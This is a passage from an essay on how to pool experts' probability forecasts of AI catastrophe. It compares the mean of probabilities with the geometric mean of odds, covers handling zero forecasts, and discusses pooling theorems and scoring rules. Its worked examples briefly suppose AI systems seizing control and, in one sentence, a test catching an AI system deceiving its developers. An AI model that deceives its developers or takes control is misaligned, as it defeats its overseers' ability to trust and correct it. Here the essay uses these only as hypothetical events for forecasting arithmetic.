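Jaime Sevilla replied the next day with three points, the first of which was that the mean has the opposite fault, since it "defers unduly" to people with high forecasts. The mean of ten forecasts can't be less than a tenth of any one of them. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 90%, the mean is 9.1%, about 90 times the forecast that nine of the ten gave. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.25%.

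This is a good objection to the mean, but the two faults aren't quite equal. The dissenter's influence on the mean shrinks as the panel grows, and in a panel of 1,000 the same person could guarantee only that the mean is at least 0.09%. A single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero however large the panel is. A very low forecast above zero can also pull the geometric mean of odds down sharply. If nine experts say 90% and the tenth says one in a billion, the mean is 81% and the geometric mean of odds gives 48%.

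Sevilla also argued that an analyst can safely ignore anyone who gives a probability of zero, because they are not taking the question seriously. This is reasonable for an anonymous online survey but less convincing for the tournament, where nearly all the zeros came from people invited for their forecasting record. They presumably meant that the risk is extremely low, and leaving them out discards that opinion along with the unusable number.

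Finally, he suggested that anyone still worried about outliers clip the forecasts, for example by raising any below the 5th percentile to that value and lowering any above the 95th percentile to that value.

### Dropping, clipping and trimming

If the most skeptical expert on the panel says 0% instead of 0.1%, the forecasts become 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The geometric mean of odds is then zero unless someone applies one of these repairs.

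| Treatment of the 0% forecast | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Drop it | 9.7% |
| Replace it with the 5th percentile of the other four (1.6%) | 6.9% |
| Replace it with 1%, as Bates did | 6.3% |
| Clip all five forecasts at their 5th and 95th percentiles (0.2% and 44%) | 4.4% |
| Replace it with 0.1% | 4.0% |
| Replace it with one in a million | 1.0% |
| Replace it with one in a billion | 0.27% |

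The highest result is more than 35 times the lowest. On the original panel, the mean of probabilities was less than four times the geometric mean of odds, so here the choice of repair matters far more than the choice between the two rules. The mean of probabilities needs no repair, and is 15.2% with the zero included and 19.0% with that expert left out.

If the analyst drops zeros, an expert can raise the pooled figure by becoming more skeptical. An expert who says one in a billion brings the figure down to 0.27%, but if they say 0% instead, the analyst removes them and the figure rises to 9.7%. A skeptic who wants to influence the result should therefore choose a tiny number over zero. Clipping at a fixed limit avoids this, because lowering a forecast can never raise the result. But the forecasts give no basis for choosing the limit, and the choice affects the result. On a panel of five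 with one zero, making the limit a thousand times smaller divides the pooled odds by about four.

Percentile limits seem less arbitrary because they come from the data, but they fail when too many forecasts are zero. Zeros made up 4.3% of the tournament's forecasts of extinction by AI, so the 5th percentile was just above zero and clipping there would have removed the zeros. They made up 6.2% of the forecasts for nuclear war, so the 5th percentile was zero and clipping would have left them in place. The 2023 survey of AI researchers has the same problem because its 5th percentile was also 0%.

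Hickman and Jacobs (2023), in *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts*, avoid this by leaving the zeros out when they calculate the percentile. Their software package, which they wrote for the Forecasting Research Institute, replaces each zero with the 5th percentile of the non-zero forecasts unless the user chooses another percentile. The replacement is always a usable number, but on a small panel it can be higher than another expert's forecast. With the usual way of interpolating between forecasts, the expert who said 0% counts as having said 1.6%, which is more than the colleague who said 1%. According to the package's manual, the pooled figures for an event and its opposite also don't add up to 1, even for the geometric mean of odds. Fixed limits at equal distances from 0% and 100%, such as 0.1% and 99.9%, avoid this problem.

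Trimming removes extreme forecasts from the calculation instead of replacing them. If an analyst drops the highest and lowest of the five, the result is the same whether the most skeptical expert said 0.1%, one in a billion or zero. The remaining forecasts of 1%, 5% and 20% have a mean of 8.7% and a geometric mean of odds of 4.9%. Trimming brings the two averages much closer together because it removes the forecasts that affect them most differently.

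The result also depends on which end the analyst trims. One of Hickman and Jacobs's methods finds the narrowest range containing a chosen share of the forecasts and averages the forecasts inside it. When set to keep four of the five, it drops the expert at 50% and gives a mean of about 6.5%. Another of their methods trims only the end further from 50%, to counter overconfidence. It drops the most skeptical expert and gives a mean of 19%, nearly three times as high.

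Replacing zeros changes the tournament's results less, because only 4.3% of the forecasts were zero. Without the seven zeros, the geometric mean of odds is 0.43%. Replacing them with the 5th percentile of the other forecasts, about one in a million by 2100, lowers it to 0.30%, and replacing them with the lowest non-zero forecast lowers it to 0.18%. The mean of probabilities falls only from 8.9% to 8.6% when the zeros are included.

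The effect of the limit that replaces each zero depends on the share of forecasters who said zero. If that share is s, making the limit ten times smaller divides the pooled odds by 10^s. This is about 1.1 for the tournament, where s is 4.3%, and 1.58 for a panel of five with one zero. An analyst who pools a small panel this way without reporting how they handled the zeros omits a choice that may have determined the result.

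## When is the mean of probabilities the right answer?

The mean of probabilities needs no adjustment when someone answers 0%, but that doesn't make it correct. The main argument for it assumes that exactly one of the experts' estimates is right and that we don't know which. This assumption is called the mixture model.

Given that assumption, the rule follows from the law of total probability. Let w₁ be the probability that the first expert is the one who is right, w₂ the probability that the second is, and so on. If the first expert is right, the probability of catastrophe is p₁. Exactly one of these cases holds, so

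P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

If there is no reason to trust one expert more than another, every w is 1/n and the formula is the ordinary mean, which is 15.2% for the panel of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%.

Alex Mennen's essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) gives three conditions for the equal-weight mean to be right: one expert gives well-calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, the others add nothing useful, and the forecasts themselves give no hint about who the good expert is. Someone who finds high forecasts of doom less believable than low ones doesn't meet the last condition and should use unequal weights. With weights of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, from the most skeptical expert to the most worried, the panel's mean is 5.6%, and the mixture model supports that figure just as well as the equal-weight mean of 15.2%.

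*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives a case that fits the model exactly. A question about "Cambridge" is equally likely to mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and 80% of the other, its overall probability is 55%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 57%. In their simulation, the claim was true about 55% of the time, though this only confirms the algebra.

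### A coin that chooses a coin

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the Future Fund's parent foundation but had no part in its contest, raised a similar case against Bates's 1.6% estimate. In his example, a fair coin toss determines which of two biased coins is tossed next. If the fair coin lands heads, the second coin has a 99% chance of heads; if it lands tails, the second coin has a 1% chance. The probability that the second toss is heads is 50%, by symmetry or by averaging 99% and 1%. The geometric mean of probabilities is 9.9% for both heads and tails.

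Bates had used odds, however, and the geometric mean of odds gives the correct 50%, because odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel out. The example counts against that rule only if the first coin is biased. Suppose it lands heads 10% of the time. In 1,000 rounds, the 99% coin is flipped about 100 times and lands heads about 99 times, and the 1% coin is flipped about 900 times and lands heads about 9 times. The probability that the second coin lands heads is therefore 10.8%, but the geometric mean of odds, with the same weights of 10% and 90%, gives 2.5%.

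The geometric mean of odds can be wrong even when the weights are equal. If a fair coin decides which of two other coins to flip, and those two land heads 49% and 1% of the time, the true probability of heads is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%.

Whether this applies to Bates's estimate depends on what the 5,000 synthetic forecasts represent. Bates described them as worlds we might be living in, and gave a 7.6% chance that we live in one where the risk is above 35%. Another reader pointed out that such worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so if the forecasts do represent possible worlds, the probability of catastrophe can't be 1.6%. Bates replied that the ordinary mean would suit numbers that had become more like outcomes, but that it was unclear whether these numbers had done so or were still forecasts. Rheingans-Yoo agreed that the two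 are different, and thought geometric means were reasonable for pooling experts' forecasts but not for averaging over the possibilities that one person considers open.

### Three outcomes that add up to 97.4%

Mennen's main objection to the geometric mean of odds applies to experts' forecasts too. For example, three experts might forecast outcomes A, B and C, exactly one of which will happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each.

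| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mean of probabilities | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The experts' odds for A are 1 to 1, 1 to 3 and 1 to 3. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 2.08, a probability of 32.47%. B and C get the same probability, so the three add up to 97.4%, although one of the outcomes must happen. As Mennen notes, any rule that treats the experts alike and the outcomes alike has to give each outcome a probability of one third.

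The shortfall is only 2.6 points here, but it grows as the experts disagree more. If each expert gives a different outcome 98% and the other two 1% each, the geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 14.6%, for a total of only 43.8%.

The standard reply is to pool all three outcomes together and rescale the geometric means, which gives each outcome a probability of one third. Mennen objects that the probability of A then depends on which other questions the experts were asked. It is 32.5% if they forecast only A or not-A, and 33.3% if they also say how they would divide the probability of not-A between B and C.

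The change is also always in the same direction. The geometric mean of the three "not A" probabilities (50%, 75% and 75%) is 65.5%. The geometric means for B and C are 31.5% each, or 63% together. Splitting an outcome can only shrink its total, so everything else gets a larger share after rescaling. An analyst would know in advance that asking about B and C can raise the probability of A but never lower it. If the answers were real evidence about A, they would sometimes have to lower it.

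Sevilla's *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* (2021) argues instead that the mistake is to merge B and C before pooling, because evidence about three outcomes can't be converted into a fixed amount of evidence about two. One reader's comment gives the example of a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. A toss of heads is evidence against "fair" if the only alternative is "two-headed", but it proves that the coin is fair if the only alternative is "two-tailed". How much the toss shifts the odds of "fair" against "not fair" therefore depends on what "not fair" consists of.

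Mennen tried to defend the geometric mean on these grounds but couldn't. He concluded that the two results differ only because the experts disagree about how to divide not-A, a disagreement that affects only the three-way calculation. Sevilla recommends working at the right level of detail but admits he can't say which level that is.

### Doom as one event or several

For AI catastrophe, the level of detail can matter a great deal. Suppose two experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. The first assigns 19% to AI systems seizing control and 1% to people misusing AI, and the second reverses these figures. Of the remaining 80%, the first assigns 79% to nobody building AGI this century and 1% to someone building it safely, and the second again reverses the figures.

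| Outcomes that the analyst pools | Mean of probabilities | Geometric means, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 20% | 20% |
| AI takeover; misuse; no catastrophe | 20% | 9.8% |
| Catastrophe; no AGI; safe AGI | 20% | 52.9% |

Both experts say 20%, but the rescaled geometric means can give half that or more than twice as much, depending on whether the analyst splits "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe" into separate outcomes. This example is extreme. If the experts divided the 20% into 12 and 8 percentage points instead of 19 and 1, splitting by cause would lower the result only to 19.7%.

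The 9.8% could be right. If the first expert has good evidence against misuse and the second has equally good evidence against a takeover, someone who hears both should consider each cause unlikely. The mean doesn't account for this possibility. But the geometric calculation assumes that a forecast of 1% reflects knowledge, when the expert may just not have thought much about that cause.

Mennen gives an example in which the lower forecast is the uninformed one. Two experts forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence 10%, and so must know something unusual about the coin. For that sequence, the mean of probabilities is 5%, but the geometric mean of odds is only 0.03%. So whether a low forecast of catastrophe deserves the extra influence that the geometric mean of odds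 gives it depends on whether a low probability is the default answer or one that takes special knowledge to reach.

### The theorem behind the mean

The mean of probabilities gives 20% in every row of the table because it has the marginalization property, as defined in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013). With this property, an event gets the same probability whether we pool the experts' forecasts for each detailed outcome and then add up the pooled forecasts for the outcomes that make up the event, or have each expert add up their own forecasts first and then pool the totals.

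Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that weighted means are essentially the only rules with this property. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, state the theorem with these conditions:

- There are at least three possible outcomes.
- The rule accepts any set of forecasts in which each expert's probabilities are consistent.
- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
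- If all the experts agree about everything, the pool adopts their shared view.

Any rule that meets all four conditions is a weighted mean of the probabilities, with fixed weights that aren't negative and add up to 1. McConway also showed that the third condition is equivalent to marginalization. The fourth is needed because a rule that always returns the same probabilities, whatever the experts' probabilities are, would satisfy the third.

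Dietrich and List point out that, under the third condition, whoever sets the questions can't change the pooled probability of snow by adding a question about hail. Likewise, an analyst who uses the mean can't raise or lower the probability of doom by asking about its causes. The drawback is that each expert's weight must be the same for every event. A panel might want to trust a biologist more about engineered pandemics and a computer scientist more about AI takeover, but if the weights vary by event, the pooled probabilities may no longer add up as probabilities must.

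The theorem isn't a reason to prefer the mean when the only outcomes are doom and no doom, because its first condition fails and the geometric mean of odds satisfies the last two as long as nobody answers 0% or 100%. It also gives no reason to weight the experts equally, since it allows a rule that gives one expert all the weight. It becomes a reason to prefer the mean when the same experts forecast several overlapping events, such as doom from each cause and doom overall, and the analyst wants the combined figures to be consistent with each other.

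The statistician Dennis Lindley doubted that marginalization is worth having. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) reports one of his objections, that a pooled forecast isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one. The paper also notes that no formula has both marginalization and external Bayesianity, the property that pooling and updating on shared evidence can happen in either order. (A rule that adopts one expert's forecasts does have both, but it hardly counts as pooling.) So none of the usual rules, including the mean, makes a pool behave like a rational person in every respect.

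Another objection is that marginalization wastes information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) credits Lindley with the point that an expert's full set of probabilities contains more information than the totals do, and adds an example. Mr. X wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. One professor gives New Jersey 85% and another gives it 90%. But Mr. X also asked whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and the second professor is certain that he is. A rule with marginalization pools the two answers about New Jersey exactly as if Mr. X had never asked about extraterrestrials.

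This is a fair criticism of applying a formula mechanically, but an analyst can read the other answers, use them to choose weights, and then take a weighted mean. Kyburg and Pittarelli concede that choosing the weights still calls for judgment, since people who believe extraterrestrials are on Earth may be good at keeping track of the celebrities they suspect of being extraterrestrials.

### Do AI experts fit the mixture model?

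Experts on AI risk seem to hold rival models of the world. One might give a 1% chance of catastrophe because they expect AI to remain a tool that people control, and another might give 90% because they expect it to pursue its own goals. If each forecast assumes that the expert's own model is correct, and one of the two models is correct, then giving the models equal weight yields the mean, 45.5%.

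But many experts have read one another's arguments and allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Sevilla tentatively proposed using the mean of probabilities for "hedgehogs", who each reason from a single model, and the geometric mean of odds for "foxes", who report what they believe after considering everything. He admitted that he had no good argument for using the geometric mean of odds for foxes.

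The calculation below suggests that hedging affects the mean less than one might expect. In the second row, each expert gives the other's model a 20% chance of being right. In the last two rows, only one expert does.

| Who allows for the other's model | Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1%, 90% | 45.5% | 23.2% |
| Both | 18.8%, 72.2% | 45.5% | 43.7% |
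| Only the skeptic | 18.8%, 90% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Only the pessimist | 1%, 72.2% | 36.6% | 13.9% |

If both sides hedge equally, the mean of probabilities doesn't change, and the geometric mean of odds moves most of the way toward it. If one side hedges more than the other, the mean of probabilities goes wrong because it favors the side less willing to compromise. The geometric mean of odds has the same problem to a greater degree.

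The 2022 tournament gives some idea of how much forecasters hedge. Its highest forecasts of extinction by AI were above 37%. Anyone who gave even a 1% chance that a forecast of 37% was right should have answered at least 0.37%, but after months of discussion, about half of the superforecasters answered less than 0.38%. Many of them must have given the most worried participants almost no weight. In this they resemble Sevilla's hedgehogs, although they may have studied the arguments for a high risk and found them very weak.

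The mixture model also fails, as Mennen accepts, if the experts hold different pieces of the evidence, because then several of them can be partly right. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two experts find independent evidence that lowers each of them to 25%. Each piece of evidence counts 3 to 1 against the event. Together they count 9 to 1, so the right answer is 10%. If everyone had started at 10% and the evidence had raised both experts to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Every ordinary average gives 25% in both cases. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that a mean that gives weight to at least two different forecasts distorts the forecasters' information and is underconfident.

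The mean works in one situation where no single expert is right. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who watch separate, equally long runs of tosses of the same coin and then forecast the next toss. If one saw 10 heads in 100 tosses and the other saw 2, they will forecast roughly 10% and 2%. Together they saw 12 heads in 200 tosses, which is 6%, the mean of their forecasts. The geometric mean of odds gives about 4.5%. AI experts aren't in this position, because no one has observed repeated cases of a civilization developing AGI.

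When forecasts cover several steps, it also matters whether one expert is exactly right or the truth lies between their estimates. Kyburg and Pittarelli show this with a coin whose chance of heads is between 10% and 50%. Averaging the two extremes gives a 13% chance of two heads (halfway between 1% and 25%) and a 17% chance of heads then tails. Someone who trusts these figures will buy a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and sell one for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads then tails. On average, this person breaks even if the coin's true chance of heads is 10% or 50%, but loses money at any value in between, including $10 a round at 30%. A mean of experts' totals for a chain like Bates's six steps carries the same risk, since it treats one expert as right about every step.

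### One wild guess about a lottery

A reader of Mennen's essay objected with a lottery example. Nine people put a ticket's chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent buy. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million, which is still five times too high, but nobody would buy a ticket because of it.

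The mean fails here because it wrongly weights everyone equally, which amounts to assuming a 10% chance that the tenth person understands lotteries and the other nine don't. Giving the tenth person moderately less weight isn't enough to fix this. Even if they had only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, their guess would add 1 in 10 million to the result, ten times the figure everyone else gave.

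A reply to the objection describes a case with nearly the same numbers and the opposite answer. Ten people are asked whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine consider the length of the sequence and the size of a typical virus's genome, and answer 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and answers 1 in 10. This time the tenth person is right, so the mean of 1 in 100 is too low by a factor of ten, and the geometric mean of odds is too low by a factor of about two million.

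Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how each person reached their answer, which the ten numbers don't show. For AI catastrophe, there is no known lottery formula or database to check. The weight given to a lone pessimist is therefore a judgment, and it can matter as much as the choice of rule. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 90%, the equally weighted mean is 9.1%, but it falls to about 1% for someone who thinks the pessimist has only a 1% chance of being the one who is right.

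## When is the geometric mean of odds the right answer?

An outlier may also be the person who knows the most. In Jaime Sevilla's main example for the geometric mean of odds, an outsider puts the probability of an event at 10%, and an insider with privileged information puts it much lower.

| Insider's forecast | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.05% | 1.04% |
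| 1 in 10,000 | 5.005% | 0.33% |

The mean is almost the same in both rows, although the insider has become ten times more confident. Sevilla objects that the outsider's vague forecast almost entirely determines the mean, even though the insider's forecast is more precise.

Mennen objected that the example assumes the insider is better informed, which neither formula takes into account. If we know this, we should give the insider more weight. With 90% of the weight on the insider, the mean in the first row falls to 1.09%. Sevilla replied that he had made the insider more knowledgeable only for illustration, and that ignoring an extreme forecast seems bad even when both experts are equally good.

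Giving the insider extra weight lowers the mean but doesn't make it more sensitive to the insider's forecast, since the second row is still 1.01%. Whether it should be more sensitive depends on why the outsider said 10%. If the 10% comes from a rival theory that has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the event's probability is at least 1%, however small the insider's forecast is. But if the outsider said 10% for lack of information, and the insider knows everything the outsider knows, the insider's forecast is the right answer. In that case, the geometric mean of odds is about 10 times too high in the first row and 33 times too high in the second, while the unweighted mean is about 50 times too high in the first and 500 times too high in the second.

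Engineers face a similar trade-off when they track a moving object with several sensors. According to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), logarithmic pooling is more sensitive to sensors that miss a real object, and linear pooling is more sensitive to false alarms. Similarly, a very low forecast of catastrophe could come from an expert whose inside knowledge rules out a danger or from one who has missed it.

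### Are extreme forecasts better informed?

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a model in which averaging log odds works better than averaging probabilities. The probability of an event starts at 50% and moves up and down as news arrives. Each expert looks at it once, at a random moment, and reports what they see. The last expert to look has the best forecast, but nobody knows which expert that is. Later forecasts tend to be further from 50%, so extreme forecasts should get extra weight, which averaging log odds gives them. In the reader's simulation, this method beat the mean of probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by a wider margin when the probability moved more. Mennen had written that averaging log odds is never correct, but accepted that it won here "for compelling reasons".

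The starting point of 50% matters, though. If everyone started at 1%, an expert who now says 30% must have seen a lot of evidence, and one who still says 1% may have seen none. The geometric mean of odds of their forecasts is 6.2%, closer to the forecast that may reflect no new evidence, while the mean is 15.5%. Many people would start well below 50% for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the model gives little reason to use the geometric mean of odds for AI risk.

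Another reader suggested that each expert's log-odds might be the same correct value plus random error. Suppose the correct probability is 1%, and every expert's odds are wrong by a factor of ten, half too high and half too low. Their forecasts are then 9.2% and 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives the correct 1%, but the mean of probabilities gives 4.6%.

Mennen pointed out that this doesn't work for a single expert. If one such expert says 1%, and an error in either direction seems equally likely, the true probability is either 9.2% or 0.1%. These average to 4.6%, so the listener's estimate should be 4.6% rather than 1%. The reader conceded this, but noted that the average log-odds, unlike the average probability, would still approach the right answer as the number of experts grew.

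Under the random-error model, the geometric mean of odds is therefore the better choice for a large panel whose members have much the same evidence and make unrelated mistakes. But in the 2022 tournament, forecasts of extinction by AI were still so far apart after months of discussion that random error around a shared view is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Updating before or after pooling

Sevilla's main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is external Bayesianity. Suppose two experts give doom probabilities of 10% and 1%, and then both see evidence that is ten times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. An analyst could have each expert update and then pool the new forecasts, or pool the old forecasts and then update the result.

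| | First expert | Second expert | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Experts update, then the analyst pools | 52.6% | 9.2% | 30.9% | 25.1% |
| Analyst pools, then updates the pool | – | – | 36.8% | 25.1% |

The geometric mean of odds gives 25.1% either way. The evidence adds 2.3 to each expert's log-odds, so it also adds 2.3 to their average. This works with unequal weights too, as long as they add up to 1.

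The mean of probabilities depends on whether the forecasts are pooled before or after updating on new information. Dietrich and List warn that this would let someone influence the group by choosing when to disclose information. In the example, a person who wanted a high figure would wait until the analyst had pooled the forecasts.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula that gives the same result whether the experts update on evidence before or after pooling their probabilities. The experts must share a "common likelihood", meaning they agree on how probable the evidence is under each possibility. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* states the theorem for a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, where every expert considers every value possible. The other main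 condition is that the pooled density at a given value depends only on the experts' densities at that value, apart from rescaling to make the total probability 1.

For a single yes-or-no event, the geometric mean of odds isn't the only rule with this property. The median has it too when the number of experts is odd, and even a rule that always adopts the highest forecast has it. Shared evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the experts stay in the same order. For the panel of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the tenfold evidence raises the median from 5% to 34.5%, whether the experts update before or after their forecasts are combined.

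Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) described the whole family of rules with this property in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Dietrich and List explain that the family includes geometric pools whose weights depend on the forecasts, as long as shared evidence doesn't change the weights. The median is one of these pools, with all the weight on the middle expert. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions needed to exclude such rules to be technical and "arguably not independently compelling".

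The condition that experts agree on how likely the evidence is under each outcome is demanding for AI risk, because they often disagree about what a piece of evidence shows. Suppose one expert starts at 10% and another at 1%, and a test then catches an AI system deceiving its developers. The first expert considers this result ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and moves to 52.6%. The second considers it equally likely either way and stays at 1%. The geometric mean of their odds now gives a probability of 9.6%. An analyst who pooled their odds before the test would reach the same 9.6% only by multiplying the pooled odds by 3.2, the geometric mean of the experts' factors of ten and one.

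Neyman describes the logarithmic pool similarly. If the experts started from the same probability, the pool is what a hypothetical expert would believe after receiving evidence of average strength. That average is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows how to interpret the test, but it is wrong if one of the experts has interpreted it correctly.

### Evidence about the experts themselves

Mennen considers external Bayesianity undesirable for a rule that weights experts equally, because new evidence should change how much we trust each expert. Suppose the evidence in the table had a probability of 0.5 if doom was coming and 0.05 if it wasn't. The expert at 10% would have given it a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, and the expert at 1% would have given it 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0545. The first expert predicted the evidence better, so if we trusted the two experts equally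 before, their weights should now be about 64% and 36%.

With these weights, the mean of the updated forecasts is 0.64 × 52.6% + 0.36 × 9.2%, or 36.8% before rounding the weights, which is what the analyst got by pooling first. The mean of probabilities gave two different answers only because the analyst who updated first kept the old weights. With the new weights, however, the geometric mean of odds gives 31.7%, which no longer matches the 25.1% from pooling first.

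The difference can be much larger when the evidence rules out an outcome. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out that logarithmic pooling also gives the same result whether we pool before or after learning that some outcomes won't happen. The two experts from the previous section both put catastrophe at 20%. One gave 79% to nobody building AGI this century and 1% to someone building it safely, and the other reversed these figures. If somebody then builds AGI, the first expert's probability of catastrophe rises to 95.2%, and the second's to 20.2%.

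| | Mean of probabilities | Rescaled geometric means |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then learn that AGI exists | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| Learn that AGI exists, then pool with equal weights | 57.7% | 69.2% |
| Learn that AGI exists, reweight the experts, then pool | 33.3% | 35.2% |

The first expert gave AGI only a 21% chance and the second gave it 99%. After AGI arrives, an analyst who thinks that one of them has the right model should give the first a weight of about 17.5% and the second about 82.5%. The 69.2% stays the same in either order because its calculation leaves out what the arrival of AGI reveals about the two experts.

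Mennen's reply is convincing under the mixture model, where each expert's weight is the probability that they are right. It is less clear how to reweight experts who have all absorbed one another's arguments and could all be partly right. Sevilla was unsure he understood the objection, since he didn't see pooling as a source of new information about the experts. He also considers external Bayesianity a weaker argument for the geometric mean of odds than the evidence on accuracy, because the mean of probabilities also has attractive theoretical properties.

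### The link between scores and averages

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give another argument, which doesn't depend on where the forecasts came from. Someone who knows nothing about a question and will be scored on a forecast could copy an expert chosen at random. The paper shows that, whatever the outcome, a pooled forecast scores better than this would on average, unless the experts all agree. The pooled forecast that guarantees the largest improvement depends on the scoring rule.

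If one expert says 10% and another says 50%, a forecaster who copies one of them at random has an expected Brier penalty of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. The expected log penalties are 1.498 and 0.399, respectively. The table shows how much each pooled forecast improves on these penalties.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Log, event happens | Log, event doesn't happen |
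|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (mean of probabilities) | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.294 | 0.043 |
| 25% (geometric mean of odds) | −0.0325 | 0.0675 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 30% guarantees an improvement of 0.04 over a random expert's expected score, while a forecast of 25% does worse than that expected score if the event happens. Under the log score, 25% guarantees an improvement of 0.112, and 30% guarantees only 0.043.

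The reason is how much larger a forecaster's penalty is if the event happens than if it doesn't. For a forecast of p, the Brier penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, a difference of 1 − 2p. This difference is 0.8 for the expert at 10% and 0 for the one at 50%. The average is 0.4, which corresponds to a forecast of 30%. Because 1 − 2p is linear in p, averaging the differences is the same as averaging the probabilities. For the log score, the difference is −ln p + ln(1 − p), which is the negative of the log-odds. Averaging these differences therefore means averaging the log-odds, which gives 25%.

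Neyman and Roughgarden also interpret the pool as a compromise. The experts' average loss, compared with a perfect forecast, would be smallest if the pooled probability were the true one. This compromise is again the mean of probabilities under the Brier score and the geometric mean of odds under the log score.

Beating a randomly chosen expert is a weak standard, and the theorem doesn't show whether 25% or 30% is closer to the truth. Neyman thinks the reasons for choosing a score are also reasons for choosing an average. He doesn't take the theorem as advice to match the average to whatever score is in use. Someone who considers 1% and 0.01% importantly different has a reason to prefer both the log score and the geometric mean of odds, while someone who would round both to zero may as well use the Brier score and the mean.

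### Shared, exaggerated and independent evidence

Tammet and colleagues ask when combining two forecasts with each formula gives exactly the right probability. The mean of probabilities is exact for rival cases, as with the two Cambridges. They find three situations in which the geometric mean of odds is exact, but none fits a panel of AI experts well.

Two experts may base their forecasts on the same evidence. If they also started from the same probability and updated correctly, they will give the same number, and every average will return it. The shared evidence should be counted only once, but this doesn't favor the geometric mean of odds over the mean of probabilities.

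The geometric mean of odds is also right when two experts have independent evidence and both exaggerate it by doubling their log-odds. Suppose they start at 50%, and one finds evidence that counts 2 to 1 against the event while the other finds evidence that counts 20 to 1 against it. Together, the evidence counts 40 to 1 against the event, so the right answer is 2.4%. After doubling their log-odds, the experts report odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 400, or 20% and 0.25%. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to 40, which is correct, while the mean of the probabilities is 10.1%.

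The geometric mean of odds is right in this case only if the experts' exaggeration matches the size of the panel. Averaging two experts' log-odds gives half their sum, so each expert's log-odds must be twice as large as the evidence justifies to make up for it. With five experts, they must be five times as large. An expert whose evidence justified odds of 1 to 3 would have to report odds of 1 to 243, a probability of about 0.4%.

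The third situation is pooling whole distributions rather than single probabilities. Suppose two tests of an AI model find 12 failures in 20 tasks and 18 failures in 20, and each tester gives a distribution for the model's true failure rate, starting with all rates equally likely. Pooling the two distributions geometrically gives the same distribution as a single test with 15 failures in 20. This avoids counting tasks twice if the two tests might overlap. But it doesn't justify taking the geometric mean of odds of two single forecasts. In the coin example from the previous section, where one person saw 10 heads in 100 tosses and another saw 2, pooling the distributions would give roughly the correct 6%, but the geometric mean of the two forecasts' odds gives 4.5%.

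Dietrich and List similarly distinguish shared from private information. They consider geometric pooling plausible when the experts have the same information but interpret it differently. If each expert has private information, the group knows more than any member. When several climate experts have each found separate evidence that raised their probability to 90%, the pooled probability should be above 90%, but any average of their probabilities would be exactly 90%.

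For independent evidence, the right method is to multiply the odds and correct for the shared starting point. If n experts all started from the same probability, then

combined log-odds = (sum of the experts' log-odds) − (n − 1) × (starting log-odds).

The correction is needed because every forecast already includes the starting point, which should count only once. For the two experts from the previous section who each went from 50% to 25%, the starting log-odds are 0. The formula gives the correct answer of 10%, while both averages give 25%.

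Unfortunately, the result depends heavily on the starting point. The table applies the formula to the panel of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%.

| Probability from which all five experts started | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92.7% |
| 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.09% |

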